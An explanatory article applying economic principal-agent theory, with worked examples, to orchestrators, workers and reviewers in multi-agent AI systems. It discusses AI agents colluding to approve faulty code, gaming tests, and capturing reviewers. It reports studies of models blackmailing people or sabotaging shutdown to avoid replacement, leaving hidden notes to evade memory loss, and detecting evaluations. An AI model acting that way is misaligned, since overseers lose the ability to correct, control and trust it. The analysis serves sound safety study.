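# Principal-agent problems, collusion and capture in the oversight of many AI agents

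## What is a principal-agent problem, and how does it arise among AI agents?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may have somewhat different goals. Shareholders have this problem with managers, voters with officials, and home sellers with estate agents. Economists developed the theory for such cases, mostly since the 1970s. It now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. Companies hand long tasks to groups of these agents, which divide the work among themselves and report back when they have finished. Whoever orders a piece of software from such a group is a principal, and has usually not seen most of what the agents did.

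Firms and governments use several remedies for principal-agent problems with human subordinates, such as pay tied to results, supervision, audits, separation of duties (no one person both makes a payment and approves it) and protection for whistleblowers. Whether a remedy also works for AI agents depends on which part of the problem it treats, so it helps to consider each part separately.

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the source of the modern account of agency costs, opens with that passage. The economist Stephen Ross had defined the agency relationship three years earlier, and Jensen and Meckling added a way to total its costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits, pay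 policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal or will pay compensation if it does. Even then, the agent's decisions differ somewhat from the best ones for the principal, and Jensen and Meckling call the money value of this difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. A sensible principal therefore does not try to eliminate the difference entirely, since at some point another dollar of monitoring saves less than a dollar.

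Jensen and Meckling analysed only owners and top managers, but they noted that the same costs arise at every level of an organisation. A manager needs the cooperation of divisional heads but cannot control them perfectly either, and so loses something to them. This many-layered case is the one that matters for groups of AI agents, and Jensen and Meckling thought it harder than the one they solved.

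In their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain that the incentive problem in delegation requires both conflicting objectives and private information. If the objectives conflict but the principal sees everything, a contract that spells out the required conduct is enough. If the objectives coincide, information may still be scattered among many people, but the remaining problem is coordination, which economists had studied separately as the theory of teams.

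Private information comes in two forms. Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, is conduct after delegation that the principal cannot observe, such as an employee slacking when nobody is looking. Hidden information, or adverse selection, is what the agent knows about itself or the task before delegation and the principal does not, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing. Better management would not simply remove either problem. Kenneth Arrow, quoted by Laffont and Martimort, remarked that a principal picks an agent for specialised knowledge and therefore can never hope to check the agent's performance completely.

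### A worked example

Take an agent whose work either succeeds, which is worth 2,000 to the principal, or fails, which is still worth 500. If the agent makes an effort, the chance of success is 2/3; otherwise it is 1/3. Effort costs the agent 10. The principal sees the result and cannot see the effort. (The set-up comes from a gold-mine illustration in Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. The payments below follow from the formulas of Laffont and Martimort and differ from the ones in that illustration.)

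Under a flat wage the agent gains nothing by working hard, so it does not. The principal then pays the lowest possible wage, which here is zero, and expects a return of 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000. Effort would cost 10 and raise the expected return by 500, to 1,500, but this gain is lost under the flat wage.

Now suppose the principal pays a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. Effort raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 1/3, so effort is worth *b*/3 to the agent. The agent works only if *b*/3 ≥ 10, so the bonus must be at least 30. With a bonus of exactly 30, the agent expects to receive 2/3 × 30 = 20, spends 10 on effort and keeps 10. That surplus is the agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond what it needs to take part because the principal cannot see everything. The principal's expected profit is 1,500 − 20 = 1,480.

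| Arrangement | Paid on success | Paid on failure | Agent's expected gain after effort | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage of zero, no effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Effort visible, paid at cost | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,490 |
| Bonus only | 30 | 0 | 10 | 1,480 |
| Bonus and fine | 20 | −10 | 0 | 1,490 |

The row with visible effort is the benchmark. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result delegation produced. It is 490 under the flat wage and 10 with the bonus.

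In the last row, an agent that can pay a fine of 10 for failure needs a bonus of only 20, and its expected pay just covers its effort. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal is as well off as if effort were visible, and could even sell the mine to the agent for 1,490 instead. An agent with nothing to lose keeps a rent because it cannot be fined. An agent with assets of 4 could be fined only 4, so it would get a bonus of 26 and keep a rent of 6. An agent that dislikes risk would also want extra pay for bearing the chance of failure.

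Rewarding an agent for results costs the principal more when results reveal less about what the agent did. In the example above, success is a fairly good sign of effort. If effort raised the chance of success only from 1/3 to 2/5, the bonus would have to be 150, the rent would be 50, and the principal would end up with 1,040, compared with 1,090 if effort were visible.

Rent also distorts what the principal asks for. If success were worth 545 and failure still 500, and effort still raised the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, effort would bring in 15 on average and cost the agent 10, so it would be worthwhile. But the principal would have to pay 20 on average to get it, and would rationally settle for careless work.

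Hidden information makes the problem even worse. Suppose there are two equally common types of agent that the principal can't tell apart. Effort costs the first type 10 and the second 40, and the second needs a bonus of 120. A principal who wants effort from both must offer 120 to both, because every agent will claim to be the second type. The first type then earns a rent of 70 instead of 10.

### Inside an AI organisation

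*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term AI organisation for a system of language models in which the agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. One of the systems built for the study is a software team that starts from a document describing the product, its business purpose and the conditions it must meet. A project-manager agent (more generally, an orchestrator) breaks the job into parts and assigns each part to a coding agent in a ticket. The coding agents work at the same time on shared code, with access to its files and to a terminal. When one finishes a part, it asks another agent for approval, and that agent approves or rejects the work with comments. The coding agents have no other way to communicate with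 each other.

If a person writes the document at the start and signs off the program at the end, the result is a fair picture of a present-day AI organisation: a human, an orchestrator, several workers and a reviewer. The orchestrator is the human's agent and the workers' principal. The reviewer is an overseer, whose job is to check agents on the principal's behalf. It is also an agent, so somebody would have to check its diligence too.

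Rauba and colleagues identify several sources of private information in such a system. The first is the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Each worker's window contains its instructions, the files it has opened and the error messages it has received, but the orchestrator gets only a report. The second is the worker's reasoning. Systems often do not pass on the intermediate steps a model writes on its way to an answer, and when they do, those steps may misdescribe how the model reached the answer. Both sources lead to hidden action. The third is the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A developer can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. This is hidden information, present before the work begins. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating deployment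 as the equivalent of signing the contract, though they admit that the notion of a contract is ill-defined here.

Rauba and colleagues argue that inspecting AI agents takes substantial time and effort, even if the agents, unlike employees, can be made fully transparent to one another, now or with better tools. A person who must read every step may need longer than the task itself would have taken, and an orchestrator that takes in the context windows of all its workers runs out of space in its own. If inspection took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate. This seems to rebut the claim that the principal can see everything, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that the principal can see anything it chooses to look at. Developers can record every command and message and review them later, which no manager of people can do. They still lack the attention to check all of that text,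 and they don't understand the models' weights well enough for more reading to help.

So one of the two ingredients is clearly present. The other, conflicting objectives, is harder to establish. It is a separate question whether AI agents have interests that an incentive such as the bonus of 30 could appeal to. But an organisation can stop serving its principal's purpose even without conflicting objectives.

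### Slippage, collusion and capture

Suppose a hospital employee asks for a program that texts patients before each appointment, and adds that it must never message anyone who has opted out. An orchestrator passes the job to a worker agent, which writes the code. A second agent reviews the code, and the employee signs off. Weeks later, patients who had opted out are getting messages. This could have happened in at least three different ways.

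In the first story, the orchestrator's ticket asks for "reminders to all patients with an appointment in the next two days" and omits the opt-outs. The worker builds what the ticket describes. The reviewer checks that the code matches the ticket and approves it. The employee reads that all tests pass, and signs. This is slippage, in which the purpose gets lost as instructions and reports are passed along the chain, without anyone intending it. It would have happened even if every agent had shared the employee's aim, and a larger bonus would not have helped, because the worker never received the opt-out rule. The problem is therefore closer to the theory of teams than to the gold mine.

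Shen and colleagues found something very like this in their transcripts. In one task, the software had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. Single agents mostly built a language-model predictor with hard-coded safeguards around it (30 of 50 runs), while AI organisations mostly built the predictor without them (37 of 50 runs). Shen and colleagues think each worker in an organisation reasoned only about its own part of the task, and that conditions nobody had written into the ticket were often dropped. The counts are fairly solid, but the explanation rests on a qualitative reading of transcripts. The effect also varies with the model. These runs used Claude Opus 4.1, and with the later Opus 4.5 the ethical gap between organisations and single agents nearly vanished in two of the three settings compared, but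 stayed the same size in the news task.

In a second case, the ticket does contain the rule. The worker's code fails the test for opt-outs, so the worker gets it to pass by making the program recognise the invented patients in the test. The reviewer detects the trick and approves the code anyway. The two agents take turns reviewing each other, and the system scores each by the number of tickets it closes, so each scores higher if both approve faulty code. This is collusion, coordination among agents that benefits them or raises their assigned scores at the principal's expense. The exchange of approvals is a side contract, a deal between subordinates that the principal did not authorise. The agents need not discuss the deal, since it can form through repeated mutual approvals. Agents can also coordinate openly and in large numbers, as OpenAI's agents did over an unsanctioned message board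 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Capture can happen without a trade, when an overseer adopts the viewpoint of those it oversees. Suppose the reviewer only reviews, and its score does not depend on approving anything. It rejects the worker's first version because of the opt-outs. The worker replies that the list is out of date, that few patients are on it and that a later release will deal with them. After twenty such exchanges, most of the reviewer's context is the worker's account of the project, and the reviewer approves code it would have rejected at the start, giving the worker's reasons. Nobody rewarded the reviewer for this, and the worker need not have planned it.

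The unwanted messages are identical in all three stories, but changing the arrangements might show which one occurred. Showing the reviewer the employee's original request would fix the slippage, but it wouldn't help with collusion or capture, where the reviewer already had the rule. Ending the turn-taking and changing the scores would remove the reason for the side contract, but a captured reviewer would remain captured. Restarting the same model as reviewer without the twenty exchanges should undo the capture, but under the old scoring the new copy would have the same reason to trade approvals.

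Actual cases can be harder to classify. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and asked the agent responsible for ranking the articles to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen and colleagues call this deference, and report that reviewers more generally tended to run the existing tests and approve without looking for conflicts with their own work. Collusion would require some return for the approval, and the only visible candidate is closing the ticket. Capture would require a gradual shift in the reviewer's standard, which a single approval cannot show. Slippage at the last step is probably still the nearest description, although it fits awkwardly because the reviewer had evidently dealt with the same trade-off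 in its own work. A reasonable check would be to repeat the review with an explicit instruction to compare the two algorithms. If the agent then objected, the first approval was an oversight, and if it approved again, capture would start to look more likely.

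## Does the theory hold for an agent that is trained instead of hired?

Economists built principal-agent theory for agents who come with their own aims, like the agent in the gold mine, who wanted money and disliked effort before being hired. An AI agent gets its dispositions from the company that trains it, and people who study AI disagree about how much of the theory carries over.

Part of the disagreement began with a broader question, whether more capable AI would leave people worse off. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a slow catastrophe. In his account, AI makes it easy to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police. These measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted, some systems start to seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency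 Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a prediction about agents failing their principals, and that nothing in the large literature on such failures supports it.

Hanson thinks it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. They do in the gold mine example, where multiplying every sum by ten raises the bonus to 300, the rent to 100 and the principal's profit to 14,800, so both sides gain. Hanson argues that for people to end up worse off, the losses would have to outgrow the gains by a very wide margin.

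Hanson then lists what economists have found to make agency harder: hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience and risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace, principals who can threaten extreme outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not on the list, and economists' models still predict modest losses even though they usually assume that agents reason perfectly. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and he suspects the opposite. He therefore places the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

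The argument depends heavily on "all else equal". Intelligence may not make agency problems harder by itself, but a more capable agent's work is often harder to check, which means more hidden action. Copying a model helps the principal by making each agent easy to replace, but it probably also makes coordination among agents easier, which hurts the principal. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's whole list and still expect problems with AI agents.

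The models also generally assume that the principal reasons as well as the agent does. The principal cannot see which action the agent took, but knows every action that was possible. Suppose the mine agent can also buy gold on the firm's credit and scatter it in the shaft, at no effort, leaving the firm a debt of 5,000. Honest work under the bonus contract leaves the agent 10 on average, whereas scattering the gold earns it 30 for certain. The principal records a success worth 2,000 and pays the bonus, but loses 3,030 overall once the debt falls due. A principal who had thought of the trick would have checked the accounts. The principal can't discover the problem from the model in which a bonus of 30 is the right answer, because that model doesn't include the trick among the agent's possible actions.

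Economists can add an overlooked action to a model, and a few have, but the bad result then follows almost directly from the assumption. Simple models can still be useful, as supply and demand is, but economists can't use this one to estimate how likely a principal is to overlook something catastrophic. The models leave out exactly the case that the two sides disagree about. A commenter on Hanson's post dismisses objections of this sort as generic excuses, since no literature covers every combination of assumptions, but that reply would be fair only if the omitted case were a minor one.

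The theory also assumes that agreements can be enforced. The principal in the mine can pay or withhold the bonus as agreed, with a court to enforce the agreement, but an AI system strong enough to defy courts and police would not be bound by it. One answer is that people delegate to software by writing instructions and shaping its motivation, so the motivation itself serves as the contract and needs no court. The difficulty is then whether training produced the intended motivation. A second answer is that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to their terms. They might, if the trouble showed early and their competitors stopped too.

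Competition between agents would not necessarily eliminate rents, even when copies are cheap. Suppose a rival offers to work the mine for a bonus of 25. Effort would then be worth only 25/3, or about 8.33, to the rival but would cost it 10, so it would take the job and shirk. The principal does better to reject the offer and pay 30. Rent is also a narrow measure of harm. An agent could save ordinary rents for years and then use them against its former principal, and no model of the original job would include that damage.

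Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect disaster merely because agents get smarter, but it is of very little use for judging extreme cases in either direction. Most delegation to AI agents is not extreme, because a company owns or rents the computers, keeps the logs and can stop the program. The theory has a fair chance of holding in these cases, provided that the agent has goals that incentives can affect.

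### What would an incentive appeal to?

Rauba and colleagues think the theory holds for AI agents. They argue that researchers should treat multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems because AI agents have both private information and goals that diverge from the principal's. Their evidence for divergent goals comes partly from simulations by Lynch and colleagues, in which models from all developers tested blackmailed officials or leaked secrets at least some of the time when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Rauba and colleagues classify scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals, as hidden action when an agent is already secretly working against its principal. If the agent instead behaves well until it has won trust and autonomy, they classify it as hidden information, because the agent is concealing its type.

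The classification is useful because the remedies differ. Better monitoring helps against hidden action, but an agent waiting for a chance to misbehave has done nothing yet for a monitor to catch, so the principal needs better tests before deployment. The simulations are weaker evidence about ordinary work because they show what models can do when cornered, which seldom happens to an agent closing tickets.

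In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task, and both overrode their principal's objectives. The older model, GPT-3.5, adjusted its behaviour to changes in who knew what. The newer GPT-4 was more rigid and kept to the preferences it had from training. An opportunist should react to what the principal can see, so GPT-4's conduct looks more like a settled habit that happened to conflict with the instructions than like opportunism. Both models are now old, but experimenters could easily repeat the comparison with newer ones.

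Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful about the standard remedies. Pay for performance works through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers could perhaps build it in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which bonuses would not fix. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate company policy when it meets an unfamiliar case. He also has doubts about monitoring, because people struggle to supervise systems that work faster than they do, and AI monitors may share the faults of the agents they watch. Penalties would not work either if the agent doesn't value what they take away.

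Rauba and colleagues expect the objection that real actors are not rational maximisers. They reply that developers train language models to optimise an objective, so the assumption may fit the models better than it fits people. But the principal also needs to know what the agent is maximising. The mine's owner could set the bonus of 30 only by knowing that the agent wanted money and that effort cost it 10. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, accept that AI agents are optimisers but point out that nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Some experiments suggest that language models choose among options as consistently as textbook agents, while other work disputes that they have stable preferences at all.

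### The assumptions compared

Most of the differences in the table come from Kolt and from Hadfield and Koh. The last column gives each difference's likely effect on the principal.

| Standard assumption | Human employee | AI agent | Effect on the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for wages | Wants pay, dislikes effort | Has no built-in wish for money and no inherent dislike of work | Helps, as there may be no rent to pay; hurts, as bonuses and fines may do nothing |
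| Fears dismissal | Usually | Not by default; some models have resisted shutdown in tests | Hurts: either the threat is empty or it provokes resistance |
| Has fixed preferences | Roughly, for the length of a contract | Developers can change them, but cannot be sure of the result | Helps if training works as intended; otherwise hurts |
| Has a persistent identity | One body, one legal name | No general system of registration | Hurts: records of past conduct are hard to attach to anyone |
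| Remembers earlier work | Yes, and nobody can erase it | Depends on what the system stores | Helps in testing; hurts when lessons are lost |
| Cannot be copied | True | Copying is cheap | Helps with replacement and with spreading improvements; hurts because errors spread too |
| Has private thoughts | Yes | Often writes out reasoning that developers can read | Helps, as far as the text is accurate |
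| Rarely faces the same test twice | True | Can repeat a test thousands of times | Helps, unless the agent recognises the test |

Copying an agent affects whether mistakes happen together more than how many happen. Suppose a hundred clerks each mishandle one form in a hundred, independently of one another. If they all receive the same awkward form, about one will get it wrong, and comparing that answer with the other ninety-nine makes the error easy to notice. A hundred copies of one model could have the same average error rate, but nearly all of them may get that form right or nearly all may get it wrong. Hadfield and Koh worry that firms across an economy that use copies of the same agent would make correlated mistakes that don't average out.

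Repeatable tests are probably the principal's greatest new advantage. A developer can put the same agent through a situation a thousand times, which an employer can't do with a job candidate, and a fault that appears once in 300 runs should show up about three times. Hadfield and Koh add that experimenters can match the stakes of a real deployment, which is rarely possible with human subjects. Control over the agent's memory also helps, because an agent that doesn't know whether it has been through the same situation before has trouble telling the real one from the tests. Economists have started to study how to use this to screen agents for alignment.

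All this depends on the agent not knowing it is being tested. Rauba and colleagues, citing experiments from 2024, describe agents that try to infer whether they are under evaluation and adjust to the oversight they expect. Hadfield and Koh therefore look too confident when they state, in a footnote to the September 2025 version of their survey, that AI agents will be unable to tell the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. Control over an agent's memory may also be incomplete. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, expecting to lose its memory during safety tests, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

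Readable reasoning has no human counterpart, since no employer can read an employee's thoughts. It is only evidence, though, and not always accurate. Overall, the table suggests that a principal who tests thoroughly and can read the results is in a better position than one who relies on pay and threats.

### Filling the gaps in an instruction

Even an agent with no interests of its own can go wrong by following its instructions exactly. Economists' benchmark for this problem is the complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract, because the drafter would have to think of every relevant circumstance in advance, and just twenty yes-or-no circumstances combine into 1,048,576 states.

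In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores what it does, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Designers don't foresee every case, and they leave out some of the cases they do foresee because specifying them takes effort. Some things are impossible to specify with known techniques, just as a court cannot enforce a clause about something nobody can verify. Designers can also sensibly leave a gap on purpose and fill it once they know more. Gaps are therefore normal and don't imply careless drafting. In one well-known case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

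People cope with gaps in a contract because its written terms are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the case of someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. A vase appears in the way, and the contract doesn't cover vases. The carrier walks around it, because custom, the courts, the prospect of future work and perhaps shame supply an implied term. A robot rewarded per box knocks the vase over. Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem, because the vase would hardly matter if the boxes held urgent medical equipment, unless the vase were sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent must be able to consult norms outside its reward function, much as the carrier does.

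They wrote in 2018. A present-day language model has been trained on text about vases and can usually say what the carrier should do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the problem of incomplete contracts for such models, but says that its specific implications for them remain underexplored. An agent that knows a norm may still not act on it. In the news task of Shen and colleagues, the same model mostly built in safeguards when it worked alone but mostly left them out when it worked as part of an organisation.

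Economists also deal with gaps in a contract by giving the right to decide to the party whose decisions matter most in situations the contract doesn't cover. At the extreme, the principal sells the firm to the agent, as the mine's owner could have done for 1,490. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate this as rewarding an AI system for how well the whole enterprise does instead of for one narrow task. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for advertising revenue, staff retention and the company's public image, all of which would probably have suffered when Google's software labelled black people as gorillas. A broader reward covers more of what the company cares about, but still only what somebody can measure.

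### Rewards for what can be measured

The standard model recommends bonuses wherever results reveal something about effort, yet many employees get a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation that works even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to pay. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and only some of them are easy to measure. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In the paper's example, paying teachers by test scores encourages them to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on creative problem-solving.

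A small calculation shows how much this matters. A programmer spends five hours a day on new features, which the employer can count, and five on security, which the employer can't. Software needs both, so let the value of a day's work be the product of the two numbers, 5 × 5 = 25. Now the employer pays a bonus per feature. It draws *x* more hours to features, and each of these takes half an hour away from security, so the value becomes

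(5 + *x*) × (5 − *x*/2).

A mild bonus with *x* = 2 gives 7 × 4 = 28, an improvement before counting the cost of the bonus. The value peaks at about 28.1 when *x* = 2.5. With *x* = 5 it is back at 25, although the programmer now works longer, and with *x* = 10 security gets no time and the day's work is worth nothing. If every extra hour on features took a full hour from security, the value would be (5 + *x*) × (5 − *x*) = 25 − *x*². Any bonus would then lower the value, so the employer should pay a fixed wage.

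Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes weaken or omit a reward they could easily make stronger. For example, engineers can easily reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination quickly, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. Too strong a reward for speed would outweigh whatever weak reward they manage to give for courtesy.

The problem takes a different form for an AI agent than for the programmer, whose hours are limited. The agent does not tire, but it still has to fit a long task into a limited context window and computation budget. More importantly, it can often raise the measured score by directly damaging something nobody measures. The worker that made the reminder program recognise its test patients had enough time for the opt-out rule, but cheating was an easier way to pass the test. An hour's inattention can lose at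 most that hour's work, while the damage from a trick has no such limit, so the case for restrained rewards is probably stronger for AI agents than for programmers.

### Is training reward a kind of wage?

So far, "reward" has meant both a programmer's bonus and the score that a system receives in training, but the two work differently. A bonus doesn't change an employee's aims. The employee compares working with shirking and chooses, and if the bonus ends, so does the reason to work for it. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such scores, the model tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The model is not paid anything it could save or spend, and its changed behaviour remains after training and scoring end.

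Training an agent instead of hiring one could greatly benefit the principal. In the mine, the agent earned a rent of 10 because the agent disliked effort and had to be paid extra to work hard. Developers could in principle train an agent that works hard without this incentive. It would need only 10 to cover costs such as computing time, and the owner would make 1,490, the same as if effort had been visible. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can ostensibly design reward functions that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring against it unnecessary. The principal also wouldn't need to compensate such an agent for bearing risk.

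The developer's scores have the same gaps as any contract, and training on them can change the agent itself. Suppose a training run scores only whether gold turned up, and the agent sometimes scatters bought gold in the shaft. The algorithm then reinforces the scattering. A dishonest employee who cheated for a bonus might well stop once it was gone, but the trained agent carries the habit into jobs where nobody offers it anything, and the habit may spread beyond mining. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to put security holes into code that users had requested. After this training, the model also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before.

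Training resembles schooling more than pay. People change at work too, and firms try to shape their outlook, but no firm can alter an employee several thousand times and keep the version it likes best. A developer can do this with a model, but hidden information remains. The seller of a used car at least knows about the failing gearbox, whereas a model may be unable to report its own faults accurately.

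The comparison with wages works better once training has given the agent aims and the agent can foresee further training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 that an agent that expects its designers to rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the present one. An employer who wants to change a contract has to offer the employee something for agreeing, and they suggested that designers might likewise have to "buy out" a sufficiently strategic AI system. They called this part of their argument speculative. It is somewhat less speculative now, since Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

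How well the theory fits therefore depends on the stage. During training, the developer chooses what the agent will want, so formulas that take those wants as given don't apply, although the warnings about gaps and about rewarding only what is measurable still do. After deployment, the agent acts on the dispositions it has, and hidden action and hidden information arise as they do with people. A principal can still influence the agent through instructions, access and what it gets to see, but the size of a bonus is a poor guide to setting any of these. The 30 in the gold mine example was what it took to get effort from an agent whose preferences were known, and nobody has yet measured an AI agent's preferences well enough to calculate an equivalent figure.

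## How much of the original purpose survives several layers of delegation?

An agent can only serve the purpose that reaches it, however well its developer has trained it. A worker at the bottom of a large AI organisation gets its instructions from an orchestrator, which may have got them from another orchestrator, and each one summarises, interprets and leaves things out. Economists studied the same problem in government offices and firms in the 1960s and called it control loss. The term covers both unintended slippage and deliberate distortion by people who gain from it.

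In *Bureaucracy*, a volume that includes his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, the economist Gordon Tullock likened a chain of command to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Messages can be distorted this way even when nobody in the chain has a motive to distort them. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he argues that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grows with the complexity of the message.

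Downs (1964) puts more weight on motives in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a short preview of *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Officials want to do good work, but they also want income, prestige and security. When they turn an order into instructions for their subordinates, they interpret it in favour of their own section or a policy they care about. They also slant their reports to superiors, so the leaders of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too favourable and too close to their own preconceptions. Downs thought that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out, and that at worst most of what the lowest officials do has nothing to do with the leaders' goals.

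Downs also thought that a bureau is easier and cheaper to run when its members share goals, and that bureaus would rather recruit like-minded people than try to change anyone's deeper aims. An AI organisation can go much further by filling every post with copies of one model, so it should have less trouble with officials who favour their own section. The kind of error Tullock described would remain, because a copy can still misread a ticket or leave a sentence out of one.

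*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses control loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. A manager's subordinates carry out only a fraction of what the manager intends, and the loss compounds with each level. A new layer brings in many more workers, but less of each one's effort serves the firm.

Suppose a worker whose effort fully serves the firm produces 100 and costs 75, every manager has ten subordinates, and 95% of the purpose survives each handoff. Ignoring managers' pay, a firm with four handoffs between the top and the workers has 10,000 workers who each produce about 81.5, and it earns about 65,000. With five handoffs, it has 100,000 workers who each produce about 77.4, and it earns about 238,000. With six, it has a million workers who each produce about 73.5, less than they cost, and it loses about 1.5 million, so the firm earns the most with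 five.

In *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, a survey of research on the limits of firm size, Canbäck (1997) noted that no US business then had more than ten levels of hierarchy. This fits Williamson's theory but is only weak evidence for it, because Canbäck lists three other bureaucratic causes, such as weak incentives for employees, that could also keep firms from growing.

The limit in Williamson's theory depends on what workers cost. An AI agent that cost 50 instead of 75 would still be worth running after 13 handoffs, when barely half of its work served the original purpose. Cheap agents could therefore make it profitable to build deeper hierarchies than any firm would have built with people. The calculation also treats work that doesn't serve the purpose only as waste, though such work can do damage, as it did when the reminder program texted patients who had opted out.

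### The arithmetic of handoffs

If a share *a* of the purpose survives each handoff, then *a* to the power *n* survives *n* handoffs. At 95% per handoff, 81% survives four handoffs and 60% survives ten. Reports also lose something on the way up. If they keep 95% at each step too, about 66% is left after an instruction goes down four levels and comes back as a report, a total of eight handoffs.

The obvious remedy is to have fewer layers, which gives each overseer a wider span of control, meaning more subordinates to supervise directly. The table shows three ways to direct 10,000 workers.

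| Span of control | Handoffs | Overseers, including the top | Purpose surviving at 95% a handoff | Share per handoff at which only 81% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 2 | 101 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 81% |

Increasing the number of agents each overseer watches from 10 to 100 raises the surviving share of the original purpose from 81% to 90%. If the heavier load made overseers careless enough that each handoff kept only 90% of the purpose, the gain would disappear. We can't tell from this arithmetic how much an overseer can actually watch.

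A "share of the purpose" is a slightly odd quantity, but a document with twenty conditions can illustrate it. If each condition has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, about sixteen will reach a given worker after four handoffs, on average. If the conditions get lost independently, the chance that all twenty survive is under 2%, which is Tullock's point about complex messages. An average survival rate of 81% is little comfort if the missing conditions include the one about patients who have opted out.

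The effect of losing a condition also depends on where it is lost. With a span of 10, an omission in one of the top orchestrator's ten tickets affects 1,000 workers, while an omission in a ticket at the bottom affects one. If the top orchestrator misunderstands the request before dividing it up, the error affects all 10,000 workers. A principal with little time for checking should therefore probably read the first few tickets closely and only sample the rest.

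Downs recommends redundant channels of information and ways to bypass the middle of the hierarchy. These let those at the top find out how much the official channels distort, though both look wasteful. Suppose a bypass restores half of what each handoff loses. Each handoff then keeps 97.5%, and about 90% of the original purpose survives four handoffs, as much as with two layers and no bypass. In a bureau, a bypass takes up senior people's time. In an AI organisation, it can be as simple as attaching the principal's original request to every ticket, which uses some space in each worker's context window.

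### Does loss have to accumulate?

Williamson takes the share that survives each level as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, instead ask how supervision affects what employees do. They show that the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored. If employees can tell, loss of control may limit the firm's size.

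An example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose every supervisor spends 80% of their working time watching the team below. If employees know when they are being watched, they work only then, or 80% of the time. Those who are also supervisors therefore watch their own teams for 80% of that 80%, or 64% of the time. Four levels down, people work only 41% of the time, so the loss compounds as in Williamson's theory.

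An employee who slacks for a day gains 10 but loses 100 if caught. If checks are unannounced, working is therefore better whenever the chance of a check is above 10%. Supervisors face the same choice, so they also work the whole day and check the next level as often as planned. As a result, everybody works, regardless of how many levels the firm has.

Calvo and Wellisz are right that how much survives depends on how the principal arranges supervision, but their result concerns effort, and slippage happens mainly because information is lost. A worker that never received the opt-out rule will ignore it whether or not it expects a check. A checker could catch the mistake only by comparing the work with the original request, because the work matches the ticket. Unannounced checks also deter agents only if the agents care about the penalty and cannot recognise a test, and neither is certain for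 AI agents.

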